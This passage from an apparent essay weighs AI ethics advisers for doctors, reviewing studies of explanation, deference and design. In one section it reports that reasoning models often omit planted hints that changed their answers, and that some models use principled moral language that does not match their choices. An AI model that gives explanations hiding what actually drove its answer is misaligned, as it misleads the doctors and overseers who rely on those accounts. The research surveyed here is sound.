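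The top two stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% among people. Model size made little difference, and each model stayed at nearly the same stage in every dilemma. The models' stated reasons generally matched their choices, but some models used highly principled language to justify choices that the study associated with stages 3 and 4. This mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without learning to reason that way.

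The evidence for this is weaker than the phrase suggests. Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, and reasons at different stages can lead to the same action. One person may refuse to steal out of fear and another on principle, so a principled reason for a conventional choice need not be inconsistent. Two answers at the same stage can also contain different arguments. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that companies train models towards language much like that of Kohlberg's highest stages, which could produce high scores whether or not the models reason well. The study does show that an adviser's talk of dignity and rights is poor evidence that either determined its advice.

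Experiments that plant a known influence are more direct. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would have to test this before relying on their explanations.

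A safer design uses a language model to extract the facts, then applies explicit rules to reach the decision. At the seminar that Ciabattoni and colleagues describe, Ken Satoh presented a legal system of this kind, in which hand-written rules produce both the judgement and its explanation. People can then inspect every step after the extraction. With MedEthEx's rule, the doctor would have to check only five extracted facts.

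### What do explanations do to their readers?

Most experiments on this concern advisers outside ethics, and most of their participants were laypeople. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw how a simple model worked were better at predicting its answers but worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, possibly because they had too much information to take in. A doctor studying a plot of METHAD's principles might have the same trouble with an unusual patient.

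In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations did no better overall than people who saw only how confident the AI was.

Moral advice seems to influence people even without an explanation. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Their judgements moved towards the advice even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. In a 2025 experiment, the same researchers found that people followed advice without reasons as readily as advice with reasons, including when it supposedly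 came from a human moral adviser. The researchers suspect that any advice offers an easy way to escape a dilemma.

Fewer experiments examine whether explanations help people contest a decision. Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people about imagined loan decisions. Explanations made people feel that they had been fairly informed, and the chance to appeal made the procedure seem fairer. The study measured perceptions, so it does not show that explanations led to better appeals. Feeling informed has some value for the family of a patient who did not get the bed, but finding a mistaken fact behind the decision would help them more.

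Two other studies suggest how to limit deference. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that make people think before they take advice, for example by having them decide for themselves first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, although people liked them less. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations reduce overreliance when they make an answer much easier to check. The explanation "Accept, because you reported no outside pressure" meets this condition fairly well, since the doctor can go back and ask the patient.

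### Does an adviser displace deliberation?

Even an adviser that gives sound verdicts and explains them faithfully might do harm if doctors stopped thinking about their patients' dilemmas. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills argues that people who take a moral verdict on trust may do the right thing without understanding why it is right. They could not work out what to do if the case were slightly different. A doctor in this position would struggle to explain the decision to the patient's family. An ethics committee that always began with the program's answer might also never hear from the member who would have noticed that the brother was answering the patient's questions.

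Doctors already take advice from colleagues and ethics consultants, and the 2025 experiment suggests that people defer to human advisers too. But doctors can consult a program at any hour and as often as they like, so they could come to rely on it far more often.

A better reply is that an adviser can be designed to make the doctor deliberate. The doctor could record a decision and a reason before seeing the advice. The program could then show a precedent that conflicts with that reason and ask how the present case differs. In the case of the believer under pressure, the program would reject "his life is in danger" as a reason for trying again, and the doctor would have to think about the family. This takes longer than reading a verdict, and a busy doctor may resent it.

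An experiment could test whether such a design works. After using the adviser for some months, doctors could judge new patients without it, including pairs of patients who differ in one important fact. If the adviser had taught them something, they should notice that fact more often than colleagues who had never used it, but if they had only got used to being told the answer, they would do no better and possibly worse.
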